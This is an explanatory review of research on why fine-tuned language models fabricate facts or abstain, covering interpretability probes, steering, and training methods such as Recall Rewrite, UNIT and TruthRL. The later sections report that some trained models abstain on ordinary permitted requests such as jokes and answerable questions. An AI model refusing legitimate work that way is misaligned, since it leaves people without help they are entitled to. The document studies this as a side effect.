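Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, which OpenAI changed to 2% the same afternoon. The rate for the older GPT-5.6 Sol went from 12.2% to 9.4%. These changes lowered Astra's rate from about a third of the older model's to about a fifth. OpenAI said it had made fixes so the numbers would be its best estimate of the models' performance. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* describes Astra's factuality as state of the art.

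The rates of 2% for GPT-6 Astra and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra are for different versions, but a gap that large probably comes mostly from differences between the tests. If a rate is calculated over all answers, a model that can answer most of the questions will have a low rate, regardless of what it does when it doesn't know the answer. The formula used by Artificial Analysis excludes questions the model gets right, so its rate mostly reflects how the model behaves when it doesn't know the answer.

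### Why a difference between models doesn't identify its cause

Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.2 Astra differ in their pretraining data, probably in their size, and in every stage of fine-tuning. Without the base models, outsiders can't tell whether Google's fine-tuning taught Argon to abstain or OpenAI's taught Astra to guess. The rates also cover different questions in practice, because each model's rate includes only the questions it didn't answer correctly.

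Comparing checkpoints from one model family controls for size and pretraining, but each new stage still changes both the data and the training method. The answers in OLMo 3's preference data might have taught it to abstain, and SFT on the preferred answers alone might have had the same effect. To find out, a researcher could train one copy of the SFT checkpoint with DPO on the preference pairs and another with SFT on only the preferred answers, then compare how often they abstain.

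The order of the stages also matters. OLMo 3 abstained on only 9 biographies after SFT, so DPO could raise that number a lot but could hardly lower it. The same DPO data might have had a different effect on a model that already abstained on 200. Base models are also hard to compare with later stages because they don't reliably treat a prompt as a question, so some of the improvement that AbstentionBench found during SFT may come from the model learning to reply in a recognizable way.

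Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 both went through DPO after SFT, yet one became less likely to give up right answers and the other more likely, so the name of a stage is a poor guide to its effect. Experiments that vary a single factor, such as Atmakuru and Goyal's comparison of rewarded and unrewarded claims within one training run, are better for identifying causes. Only the released checkpoints show how those causes combine at full scale, and so far they cover only a few training recipes.

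## Evidence from inside the models: lost knowledge or unreported ignorance

Comparing checkpoints shows how often a model fabricates, but not what happens inside it when it does. A fine-tuned model that names the wrong capital for Toledo District may have lost the fact, or it may still store the fact but fail to retrieve it. If it never had the fact, it may have lost an internal signal that the fact is missing, or it may still have that signal and answer anyway. In that last case, developers only need to train the model to act on the signal.

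### How a probe works

As a transformer processes text, each layer produces a hidden state for every token, which is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A probe is a small classifier that tries to read one piece of information from that list, such as whether the model's answer is right. The simplest kind multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and turns the total into a probability:

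p = σ(w · h + b)

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, (3, 1) for a question the model can answer and (1, 2) for one it can't. With weights of 1 and −1 and a constant of zero, the totals are 2 and −1, which σ turns into probabilities of 88% and 27%. Researchers find the weights by collecting hidden states from many questions, labeling each by whether the model answered correctly, and fitting the weights to those labels. They then test the probe on new questions.

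A successful probe shows that the hidden state contains the information, but the rest of the network may not use it. The probe's weights define a direction in the space of hidden states. Researchers can test whether this direction matters by pushing the hidden state along it while the model runs, which is called steering. If the output changes as expected, the direction can at least influence what the model does.

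### Names the model recognizes

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for a direction that separates familiar names from unfamiliar ones. They asked base models from Google's Gemma 2 family about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

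The study used a sparse autoencoder instead of a probe. This is a separate network that learns to rebuild each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In the 2B model, one direction was active mostly on known entities of all four types, and another mostly on unknown ones. The "unknown" direction responds to the made-up titles "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine", and the "known" direction to the real "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine". The "unknown" direction was also more active on songs released after the model's training data ended.

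Ferrando and colleagues then steered the chat version of the model on 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the "unknown" direction made it decline almost all of them, and could also make it decline a question about a famous player. Removing that direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Adding the "known" direction reduced them only slightly, but in one case led the model to invent details about a nonexistent player, Wilson Brown. The removal result is the most convincing because the other results came from adding vectors about twice as large as the hidden state, which could have disrupted the model in other ways. Effects were weaker in the 9B model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

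The autoencoder learned these directions from the base model, so the signal for an unfamiliar name existed before fine-tuning. Google's fine-tuning data included examples that encourage refusals, and training on them seems to have connected this signal to refusing. This would help explain why Kang and colleagues could teach a model to abstain by training it to answer "I don't know", but only when the training questions were unfamiliar to it.

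Adding the "unknown" direction also reduced the model's attention to the name, even when the name was known. Dang and colleagues saw a similar drop after training on unfamiliar people. Perhaps such training makes a model treat more names as unfamiliar, but neither experiment tests this.

In Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a related mechanism makes declining the default. The dialogue format activates a group of "can't answer" features, which are directions much like those in Gemma. When the model is asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the name is unfamiliar, so nothing suppresses these features and the model apologizes. When it is asked about Michael Jordan, "known answer" features suppress them and the model answers basketball. Boosting the "known answer" features in the Batkin question makes the model name a seemingly random sport. Without the dialogue format, the model continues "Michael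 Batkin plays the sport of" with pickleball. The tendency to guess from pretraining remains, and the assistant format adds a tendency to decline.

A model can fabricate an answer when it recognizes a name but doesn't know the fact requested. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he didn't write. Recognizing the name activated some of the "known answer" features and inhibited the features for declining. When an intervention strongly suppressed the recognition features, the model eventually declined to answer. If this mechanism is common, models should be especially likely to guess when the person is famous but the question is obscure.

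The features explain only part of Haiku's behavior. Interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity to have an interesting effect, and activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. Still, the experiments on both models are good evidence that fine-tuning can teach a model to decline questions as well as to guess.

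### Facts a model stores but doesn't produce

A wrong answer may also come from a fact that the model has stored but can't retrieve. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measure knowledge by how well a model ranks possible answers to a question:

K = correctly ranked pairs / all pairs of one right and one wrong answer

They calculated K with several scores. Some use only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of generating an answer or of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. Another uses a probe on the hidden state.

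The scores can differ sharply. Gemma 2 9B was asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58.

| Answer | Right? | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
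| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Correctly ranked pairs | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The model would usually answer BMW, yet its hidden states contain enough information to put both right answers first.

Gekhman and colleagues repeated this with three chat models and about 1,700 questions, sampling 1,000 answers to each. The probe gave a higher average K than any output-based score for every model and type of question. The gap averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model had never generated it.

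This hidden knowledge is hard to use. Picking the answer with the highest probe score raised accuracy from 21.2% to only 23.7%, because the right answer was often missing from the samples. Adding the missing right answers to the samples raised accuracy to 32.0%.

A probe might succeed by recognizing what a plausible answer looks like, without any knowledge of the fact. Comparing answers to the same question makes this less likely, but doesn't rule it out. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* avoids the problem by testing storage without a probe. It gives a model the Wikipedia text leading up to a fact and counts the fact as stored if the model can usually supply it by continuing the text or answering a question that follows. The fact counts as recalled only if the model can correctly answer four questions about it without the text. Two are in the original direction, such as where the band Oasis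 played its first gig, and two are reversed, such as which band first played at the Boardwalk club.

Frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of 2,150 facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third. With reasoning, they still failed to recall 11% to 12%. Obscurity affected recall much more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited, but it directly recalled only 63.3% of the stored obscure facts, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. Most models did worse on reverse questions, but not when the right answer appeared in a list of options.

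The two standards exaggerate the gap between storage and recall, since storage requires only one success while recall requires all four. Wikipedia facts are also more widely published than most, so the result doesn't extend to a researcher's birthday that appears once or never in the training data. But it shows that recall can be the main problem for well-documented facts.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* suggests that a different prompt may be enough to elicit knowledge that seems visible only to a probe. That is plausible for the *Inside-Out* results, which came from tests with one wording per question and no supporting text.

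Both studies show that a wrong answer is poor evidence that a model has lost a fact. This makes it more likely that much of the factual forgetting after SFT is a failure of recall, as the recovery under KnownPatch already suggested. But neither study compares a model with its own base version, so neither shows that fine-tuning made the facts harder to recall.

### The same signals before and after fine-tuning

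Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared base models with their fine-tuned versions, mainly in the Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B families. They first looked for where the models store facts. They gave a model pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France", and asked it to judge each as true or false. Then they copied hidden states from the run on the true statement into the run on the false one, one position at a time, to see which copies pushed the judgment towards "TRUE".

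In the Llama family, the resulting maps for base and fine-tuned models correlated at about 0.98 or higher. Hidden states from the base model also nearly always worked when copied into a fine-tuned one, but copying in the other direction often failed. Fine-tuning therefore kept the old representations of facts usable and added new ones.

The models' signal for truth also survived fine-tuning. Du and colleagues defined this signal as a direction, the average hidden state for true statements minus the average for false ones. On statements about cities, a probe built from the base model correctly classified 95.9% of the fine-tuned Llama model's hidden states, compared with 94.7% for a probe built from the fine-tuned model itself. The difference was below 4 percentage points on all six sets of statements. Steering with the base model's direction flipped the fine-tuned models' true-or-false judgments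 about as well as steering with their own.

Refusal of harmful requests was different. Adding the finished Llama model's refusal direction made it refuse every harmless request in the test, but adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8% of them. These results fit the idea that fine-tuning mostly changes how a model responds to what it represents. They are only indirect evidence about guessing, though, because the experiments tested refusals of harmful requests and judgments of statements in the prompt, not whether a model detects that it lacks a fact or says that it doesn't know.

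Shi and colleagues tested a signal closer to abstention. Before fine-tuning their Llama 3.1 8B chat model on ordinary questions, they fitted probes that separated answerable from unanswerable questions. Fine-tuning made the model markedly worse at declining the unanswerable ones, but the probes still worked without refitting. The model also recovered quickly after a little training on abstention. Together, these results suggest that it kept the signal but used it less often.

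They also restored abstention by returning about 20% of the model's parameters close to their values before fine-tuning. They chose neurons (rows of the weight matrices) that mattered for abstaining but not for the new task, and added a correction to keep them compatible with the rest of the model. The average score for identifying unanswerable questions, which penalizes both misses and false alarms, rose from 52 to 73 out of 100 across five tests, and accuracy on the new task barely changed. But restoring randomly chosen neurons with the same correction raised the score to 65, so the damage seems less localized than the method assumes.

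These results concern questions that nobody can answer, and the probe tests used questions with false premises. A probe could separate false-premise questions from others by their odd content, without detecting anything about the model's knowledge. Because the starting model had already learned to abstain, the experiment shows that further SFT can hide a signal that is still present, but it doesn't show what the first round of SFT does to a base model.

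Training might weaken the signal more when the data contain many unfamiliar facts. Kaplan and colleagues found that such training also shifts the representations of real entities outside the training set.

### Confidence after fine-tuning

Training that rewards correct answers can damage the confidence signals in a model's output. Zhang and colleagues trained three models with GRPO and tested them on three sets of factual questions. Accuracy rose by 2.4 to 5.9 percentage points in every case. They then checked how well several measures of confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, including the probability of the answer, the model's judgment of whether the answer was true, and the agreement among repeated answers.

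In Llama 3.1 8B, all of these measures often became much worse after training, while most changes in the two Qwen models were modest. A probe refitted to each trained model still worked comparatively well, so the hidden states kept useful information even after the outputs had become less informative. Probes might therefore be useful for withholding doubtful answers. Unlike the transferred probes of Shi and colleagues, however, a refitted probe doesn't show that the original signal was unchanged, because it can pick up the information in a new place.

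Du and colleagues examined whether entropy neurons explain changes in a model's confidence after fine-tuning. These neurons make next-token probabilities more concentrated or more spread out without changing their order. In the open models they studied, the base and fine-tuned versions had largely the same entropy neurons, with similar properties. If GPT-4 resembles those smaller models in this respect, entropy neurons don't explain the overconfidence that OpenAI found in it after fine-tuning.

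### When a signal can be read but isn't used

A model's internal activity may signal that an answer is likely to be wrong even when the model gives that answer. Ferrando and colleagues also searched a Gemma chat model for directions that predicted wrong answers on questions it had answered. The best one was more active for a random wrong answer than for a random right one 73% of the time, and it was also active on text about undisclosed or unknown information. But declining whenever the signal was strong would also have withheld many right answers, so it may be too weak to be a good rule for abstaining.

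Asking the model what it knows doesn't reliably reveal the signal. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew an entity, it favored "Yes" even for unknown ones. Steering with the recognition directions changed these replies only slightly.

Internal states also don't signal every error. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that they mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, not whether that knowledge is true. If so, a probe should detect an invented birthday, where the model recalls nothing, more easily than a common misconception the model learned from its training data. The false claims that Atmakuru and Goyal's models memorized during GRPO might be just as hard to detect, because training reinforced them in the same way as correct answers.

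## Matching training answers to what the model knows

A fine-tuned model often still has some internal signal that it lacks a fact, so developers could try to avoid training it to answer anyway. If the training answers contain only claims the base model learned in pretraining, imitating them does not train it to fabricate. Gekhman and colleagues prevented damage late in training by removing unfamiliar question-and-answer pairs, but that is wasteful with ordinary instruction data. The Open Assistant answers that Becker and colleagues used contain 18.5 claims on average, so removing an answer because of one unfamiliar claim would typically discard about 17 others.

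Becker and colleagues call the alternative knowledge-aligned SFT. In the full version, a developer splits each training answer into claims, estimates which ones the base model knows, removes or replaces the rest, and trains on the result. This changes the data but not the training procedure, unlike Kaplan and colleagues' self-distillation and layer freezing. Nobody can read a model's knowledge directly, so versions of this method differ mainly in how they estimate it.

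### Letting the model write its own answers

The simplest method, *FLAME*, has the base model write the training answers. It assumes that a model will mostly write what it knows, so it makes no estimate for individual claims. A language model first sorts the prompts into those that need facts, such as a request for a brief history of coffee, and those that don't, such as a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon. Prompts that don't need facts keep their human answers. For each factual prompt, the base model gets five similar prompts with human answers as examples, then writes ten answers to replace the human one.

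With Llama 2 70B and 3,200 Open Assistant prompts, this raised the share of supported claims in biographies from 44.7% to 49.5%. False claims fell from 26.8 to 19.5 per biography, while true ones fell only from 21.1 to 19.9. A judge model rated the answers about as helpful as those from ordinary SFT. However, the base model reached 53.1% with a few example biographies in its prompt, so even the improved SFT left the model less accurate than it was before fine-tuning.

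The assumption behind *FLAME* fails whenever the base model fabricates, because the fabrication then becomes a training answer. Evidence Rewrite, one of two methods that Becker and colleagues introduce, adds a check. The base model drafts an answer and expands it. A language model then splits the expanded answer into claims, compares each one with passages from Wikipedia, and writes a new answer from the supported claims, or an abstention if too little is left. This removes most fabrications, but lucky guesses pass the check along with remembered facts.

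### Claim probabilities and familiarity scores

Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, start from the human answer instead and use the base model's probabilities to decide what to cut. Their method, UNIT, works as follows:

1. A language model splits each training answer into claims.
2. At each token of a claim, the base model gives its most probable alternatives. A second model marks which of them would keep the meaning and which would contradict it.
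3. The token's score is the probability of the alternatives that keep the meaning, divided by the probability of those that either keep or contradict it.
4. The claim's score is the product of its token scores.
5. UNIT cuts the lowest-scoring quarter of all claims in the data set, and a language model rewrites each answer from what remains.

Suppose an answer gives the population of Paris as 2 million. If the base model assigns 40% probability to tokens that mean 2 and 40% to other numbers, the token "2" scores 0.5. Tokens such as "about", which neither repeat nor contradict the number, don't count, so the score reflects doubt about the fact more than doubt about the wording.

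Wu and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B with eight mixtures of training data and two tests. The share of claims that were supported rose in all 32 comparisons. When they trained on all of LFRQA, a set of long human-written answers to specialist questions, that share rose from 50% to 71% on biographies for Llama, but only from 50% to 54% for Qwen. A judge found Llama's answers less informative in every comparison, while the results for Qwen were mixed. Stopping training early prevented most of the damage in Gekhman and colleagues' 2024 experiment, but it doesn't seem to be enough with long answers, since Wu and colleagues trained for only three epochs.

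The cutoff is arbitrary, because UNIT removes a quarter of the claims even if the model knows them all. The scores also depend on the preceding text, even when that text is wrong. If the model wrongly calculates that a is 3 and then adds 1 to get 4, the second step looks certain because it follows from the first. Wu and colleagues therefore apply the scores only to prompts that ask for information.

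A second version of UNIT keeps the whole answer and appends a list of the doubtful claims. The trained models flagged false claims and left true ones alone with 49% to 55% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Even the best possible cutoff on the scores themselves would have given only 57% to 66%, so the scores are weakly related to whether a claim is true.

*Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces NOVA, which selects whole training examples instead of individual claims. The base model answers each prompt several times. NOVA measures how widely the answers' hidden states are spread, since a model that knows the subject should keep giving similar answers. A second model groups answers that mean the same, and NOVA measures agreement as the share of answers in the group that matches the training answer. If six of ten answers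 name Punta Gorda and the training answer does too, the agreement is 0.6. NOVA divides agreement by spread to score familiarity. It then averages each example's rank on familiarity with its rank on quality, as judged by a reward model, and keeps the top 5% to 15%.

Llama 3 8B got 50.5% of its biographical claims right when trained on the 5% of one data set (Alpaca prompts with answers by GPT-4) that NOVA selected, partly for familiarity, compared with 41.9% when trained on all of it. Part of this gain doesn't come from familiarity, since selecting 5% by other criteria gave between 43.7% and 47.2%. Selecting by familiarity alone gave 55.6% but reduced the score for following instructions from 64.6 to 48.6. This may be partly because any model asked for a poem ten times would write ten different ones, so NOVA would treat the prompt as unfamiliar.

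### Lowering confidence on doubtful facts

Xu, Zheng and Song (2026), in *PRISM*, keep every training answer and change the loss. They mark the spans that state facts and give each sentence a risk score from 0 to 1. The loss becomes

loss = usual loss + λ × average of [risk × (−log(1 − p))]

where the average covers the factual tokens and p is the model's probability for the training token. With a risk of 0.5, the penalty is 0.35 when p is 50% and 1.15 when p is 90%, so it mostly restrains high confidence.

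The penalty applies only if the training token is already the model's first choice and would remain so after its probability was multiplied by (1 − risk). The aim is to make the model less sure of a doubtful fact without pushing it towards a different one. But if a token's risk is 1, its probability would drop to zero and it would no longer be the first choice, so under this formula the riskiest facts get no penalty. The risk scores also measure how well supported a sentence is, not whether the base model knows it.

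Averaged over three factual tests, PRISM beat ordinary SFT by 0.5 to 2.8 points on three base models, with no average loss in general skills. These tests are weak evidence about recall from memory, because the two question-answering tests supply five retrieved passages with each question and the third checks whether an answer agrees with a supplied text. In the same comparison, Xu and colleagues found that NOVA helped both Qwen models slightly but left Llama 3.1 8B about 4 points below ordinary SFT. They used a different reward model for NOVA's quality scores, which may have contributed.

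### Asking the model five ways

Recall Rewrite, the other new method from Becker and colleagues, tests each claim by questioning the base model:

1. A language model splits the human answer into claims and sets aside those that need no factual knowledge, such as opinions. These always stay.
2. For each remaining claim, it writes five differently worded questions.
3. The base model answers each question twice.
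4. The language model labels each of the ten answers as implying the claim, contradicting it or unrelated to it.
5. The claim counts as known if at least two questions get an answer that implies it and no more than two get one that contradicts it.
6. The language model removes the unknown claims from the answer with as few other changes as possible, or writes an abstention if too little is left.

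One Open Assistant prompt asks what dark matter is. The human answer describes it as a hypothetical form of matter that doesn't interact with the electromagnetic field and makes up about 85% of the universe's matter. The language model found eight claims in the answer that need factual knowledge. For seven of them, at least eight of the ten answers from Qwen 3 4B implied the claim. For the eighth, five questions asked what percentage of matter is dark, and all ten answers gave 27%. No answer implied the claim and every question produced a contradiction, so the claim failed both conditions. The rewritten answer keeps the description and drops the sentence with the percentage.

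The deleted claim, that dark matter makes up about 85% of the universe's matter, was true. The model had apparently confused that figure with dark matter's share of the universe's total mass and energy, which is about 27%. Training on "85%" would have taught the model to state a number that conflicts with what it recalls.

The questions sometimes test the wrong thing. One human answer gave 1596 as the year Warsaw became the capital of Poland-Lithuania. The base model got the year right in nine of ten answers, but the questions also asked for the city, and on three of them it named the wrong one. This exceeded the limit on contradictions by one, so the claim was removed, while an almost identical claim elsewhere in the same answer passed. About 5% of the removed claims were supported by at least six of the ten answers. Another 19% were never contradicted and were removed only because too few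 answers implied them.

### Five training sets for one base model

Becker and colleagues applied four of these methods to the same 3,468 Open Assistant examples and trained Qwen 3 4B on each version. The table shows the results for 500 biographies. The figures for unsupported claims are derived from the two columns before them.

| Training answers | Abstentions | Supported claims | Share supported | Unsupported claims (approximate) | FActScore |
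|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (standard SFT) | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% | 9,000 | 34.1 |
| *FLAME* | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% | 9,800 | 33.4 |
| UNIT | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% | 6,100 | 43.1 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3% | 5,000 | 39.9 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% | 2,000 | 76.4 |

*FLAME* didn't help here, although it had improved Llama 2 70B. A 4-billion-parameter model probably fabricates more in its own answers, and *FLAME* trains on whatever the model writes. Evidence Rewrite filters the model's answers and did better, which supports this explanation.

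UNIT is the only method that made fewer false claims than standard SFT while keeping almost all the true ones. Recall Rewrite cut false claims much further but also lost half the true ones. Compared with UNIT, it made about 2,500 fewer true claims and 4,100 fewer false ones, which is worthwhile if a false claim does at least 0.6 times as much harm as a true one does good. Recall Rewrite is less suited to familiar subjects than to obscure ones. On the 500 subjects from real chatbot conversations, which the model knew better, it made about 2,000 fewer true claims but only 700 fewer false ones, which is worthwhile only if a false claim does nearly three times as much harm as a true one does good.

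The FActScore column makes Recall Rewrite look better than it is. This version of the score averages the supported share over all 500 people and counts an abstention as 100% supported, so the 252 abstentions alone contribute 50.4 of the 76.4 points. If the standard SFT model had abstained on 252 people picked at random, its score would have risen from 34 to about 67 without any improvement in its knowledge or judgment. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that the higher score reflects a more conservative policy.

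However, Recall Rewrite's abstentions were far from random. Standard SFT wrote biographies of 248 of the 252 people, and in 224 of those biographies, fewer than 40% of the claims were true. For example, it described the Danish archer Maja Jager as a Swedish singer who had competed at Eurovision. It was mostly right about only one of the 248, Brazil's president Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva.

The biographies that Recall Rewrite did produce were also somewhat more accurate. On the 248 people both models wrote about, about 49% of claims were supported for standard SFT and 56% for Recall Rewrite. So roughly 12 points of the 20-point gain from 36% to 56% came from skipping people the standard model did badly on, and 8 came from more accurate biographies. Those biographies were also shorter, with about 18 checked claims instead of 30. The tests didn't record what the base model could answer beforehand,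 so these figures can't be used to distinguish forgetting from guessing.

Much of Recall Rewrite's advantage over UNIT depends on how many abstentions it puts into the training data. When Becker and colleagues cut these from 302 to 100, the supported share on biographies dropped to 43.9%, slightly below UNIT's. The choice of claims also mattered, since a stricter rule that required both answers to imply the claim on at least three questions raised the share to 49.8% with the same 100 abstentions. This agrees with the known-share experiment, in which abstentions in the training data had a large effect only when the other answers stayed within the model's knowledge.

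### Unanswerable questions and general skills

If Recall Rewrite taught the model to recognize gaps in its knowledge, the model should also decline questions about things that don't exist. Becker and colleagues tested this with UnknownBench, which has equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. Each cell shows the figure for standard SFT first and Recall Rewrite second. The last column is calculated from the published precision and recall.

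| What makes the question unanswerable | Declines unanswerable questions | Declines answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| False premise | 57% → 64% | 12% → 23% |
| Invented concept | 44% → 66% | 12% → 27% |
| Real question with a noun replaced by an invented one | 51% → 79% | 24% → 47% |

The model declined to answer many more of the unanswerable questions, but also about twice as many of the answerable ones. Its overall accuracy rose by 3 to 4 points on the last two sets and fell by 2 on the first, so it abstained much more often without becoming much better at choosing when to abstain. Some of the extra abstentions on answerable questions may still be appropriate, because the model can lack the answers.

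General skills changed little. The average over four tests of coding, grade-school math, instruction following and common misconceptions was 68.9 for Recall Rewrite and 69.8 for standard SFT. The largest drop was on IFEval, which checks whether an answer follows instructions about its form, and all of that drop came from abstentions. The model abstained on 30 of the 541 prompts, mostly creative ones, such as a request for a short joke about a man who works at the IRS.

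It seems to have learned this from mistakes in the rewritten data. The 302 training abstentions include replies to "Tell me a funny joke!" and to a logic puzzle about pizza that requires no outside facts. In 114 of the 302 cases, the rewriting model abstained even though at most a quarter of the factual claims had failed the test, and most of these were answers containing code. A rule against abstaining when every claim has passed would prevent only the seven clearest mistakes.

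### What the matching costs

A model can abstain on some questions without losing detail in its other answers. Alibaba's finished version of Qwen 3 4B abstained on almost as many biographies as the Recall Rewrite model but made more than twice as many supported claims (6,100) about the rest. Alibaba's version had far more training, but its results suggest that some of the Recall Rewrite model's lost detail comes from its small, trimmed training set and could be recovered.

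Recall Rewrite's questioning cost $43.98 in language model fees, about 1.3 cents per example. At that rate, a million examples would cost around $13,000, plus the computation for the base model's answers. Becker and colleagues think large training sets will need a cheaper method. Developers would also have to repeat part of the work for every new base model, because an answer trimmed for one model may contain claims outside another model's knowledge. Developers could reuse the questions, though, and writing them accounted for more than 60% of the fees.

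The approach also worked on a second model, OLMo 3 7B, though less strongly. Recall Rewrite raised the share of biographical claims that were supported from 37.3% to 47.3% and abstentions from 3 to 120, but the number of supported claims fell from 5,347 to 3,730. Both experiments used the same small set of single-turn English prompts. More data doesn't remove the original problem, since Qwen 3 4B trained on the much larger Tülu 3 set got only 34.4% of its biographical claims right. Nobody knows how trimmed answers would work at that scale, or whether their effect would last through later training stages. Shi, Zhao and Song found that rewarding correct answers during training can remove most of a model's abstentions, so it might undo this effect.

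### Supplying the missing facts instead

A developer who wants the model to state the 85% figure correctly must supply that fact. Becker and colleagues argue that SFT is a poor way to teach a model new facts, because the model needs to see a fact many times to learn it reliably and the SFT stage is comparatively small. They recommend continued pretraining (more training on ordinary text) or retrieval (finding relevant passages when a user asks and adding them to the prompt).

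In a pilot experiment for *FLAME*, retrieval made Llama 2 7B more accurate, but training it on biographies written with retrieval did not. Given a few example biographies, the model got 39.1% of its claims right from memory and 55.4% with retrieved passages. After SFT on biographies it had written with those passages, it got 35.7% right from memory, compared with 37.9% after SFT on biographies it had written unaided. DPO with the retrieval-assisted biographies marked as preferred over the unaided ones lowered accuracy to 23.5% and raised false claims to about 35 per biography. The preferred biographies were more accurate, but the model seems to have learned to produce similar detail without the passages that had supplied it.

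Retrieval can fail because the search misses the relevant passage or the model misreads it. Even with five passages supplied, the models in Xu and colleagues' comparison answered only 66% to 71% of TriviaQA questions correctly. Continued pretraining can damage a model's knowledge of old facts while teaching it new ones, as it did in experiments by Zucchet and colleagues. Either approach can be combined with matched training answers, which would still influence whether the model guesses when neither its memory nor the search provides the answer.

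## Teaching and rewarding "I don't know"

Recall Rewrite added abstentions to the training data only where trimming left too little of an answer. Other methods aim specifically to teach models to abstain. The earlier ones write "I don't know" into the training answers, and the more recent ones use reinforcement learning to reward abstaining.

### Labeling the questions a model fails

*Alignment for Honesty* (2023) aimed for a model that declines to answer when appropriate, without looking anything up, and proposed ways to measure this. *R-Tuning* (2023) and *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (2024) fine-tuned models on data that marked which questions the model couldn't answer. The 2024 paper also describes a simpler option, adding an instruction to the prompt to reply only "I don't know" when the model doesn't know the answer. This works only if the model already follows instructions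 well.

To make the labels, a developer first has to test the model on the training questions. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a version of R-Tuning as a baseline. They sampled 256 answers to each question, and if none was right, they replaced the reference answer with "I don't know". They left the other reference answers unchanged, then trained the model on this data with ordinary SFT.

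This labels very few doubtful questions. A model that gets a question right only 2% of the time still has a 99% chance of at least one right answer in 256 attempts, so SFT still trains it to answer a question it nearly always gets wrong. For R-Tuning, Zhang and colleagues instead judged each question by a single answer and trained the model to give the reference answer followed by "I am sure" or "I am unsure". That catches more doubtful questions, but it also trains the model on true answers it didn't know, which caused forgetting in the experiments by Gekhman, Kaplan and their colleagues.

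### Why the labels go stale

Each label records whether the model could answer a question when the developer tested it, but training can change that. SFT can make the model forget facts, so it may no longer know the answer to a question labeled as answerable. Reinforcement learning can improve recall, as Yang and colleagues found, so the model may become able to answer a question labeled "I don't know". Keeping the labels current would require repeatedly sampling hundreds of answers per question.

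An experiment by Wei and colleagues suggests that stale labels do harm. They used the labels in reinforcement learning, giving +1 for abstaining on a question that had failed the 256-answer test and −1 for any other response to it. If the model learned to answer such a question during training, it still got −1 for the right answer. Adding the labels to their usual reward lowered the model's score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) on CRAG, a set of factual questions, from 37.2 to 32.7. They blame the fixed labels, which is plausible, but they didn't check whether refreshing the labels would have helped.

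### TruthRL

TruthRL does not need labels for which questions the model should decline. It gives a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error, so guessing has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. Kang and colleagues had used a similar scheme. TruthRL trains with GRPO, so whether abstaining is reinforced depends on the model's current attempts.

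Suppose one of eight attempts is right, three are wrong and four abstain. The average reward is −0.25, so abstaining scores above average and becomes more likely. If four are right, two are wrong and two abstain, the average is +0.25 and abstaining becomes less likely. The direction of the change depends only on whether right answers outnumber wrong ones, so it can reverse as the model improves.

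The table shows results on CRAG for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, answering from memory. The last column follows from the other two.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% |
| SFT on the reference answers | 28.9% | 71.1% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 25.8% | 39.5% | 34.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, −1 for abstaining | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0% |
| TruthRL | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% |

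In the second row, fine-tuning increased fabrication. The starting chat model sometimes abstained. After SFT on reference answers, it never abstained and gave fewer right answers, perhaps partly because the reference answers contained no reasoning to imitate.

TruthRL reduced the error rate by 28 percentage points and the rate of right answers by less than 2. In Wei and colleagues' headline result, the model also received retrieved documents, and errors fell from 43.5% to 19.4% while right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. On questions that almost no method could answer, the TruthRL model abstained 84.5% of the time, while some of the other models gave a wrong answer nearly every time.

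Raising the reward for abstaining made the model abstain more often. With retrieved documents, it abstained on 15.4% of questions at a reward of −0.5, 24.0% at 0 and 33.7% at +0.5. Right answers fell from 57.7% to 56.6% and then to 50.5%.

### Rewarding any response without an error

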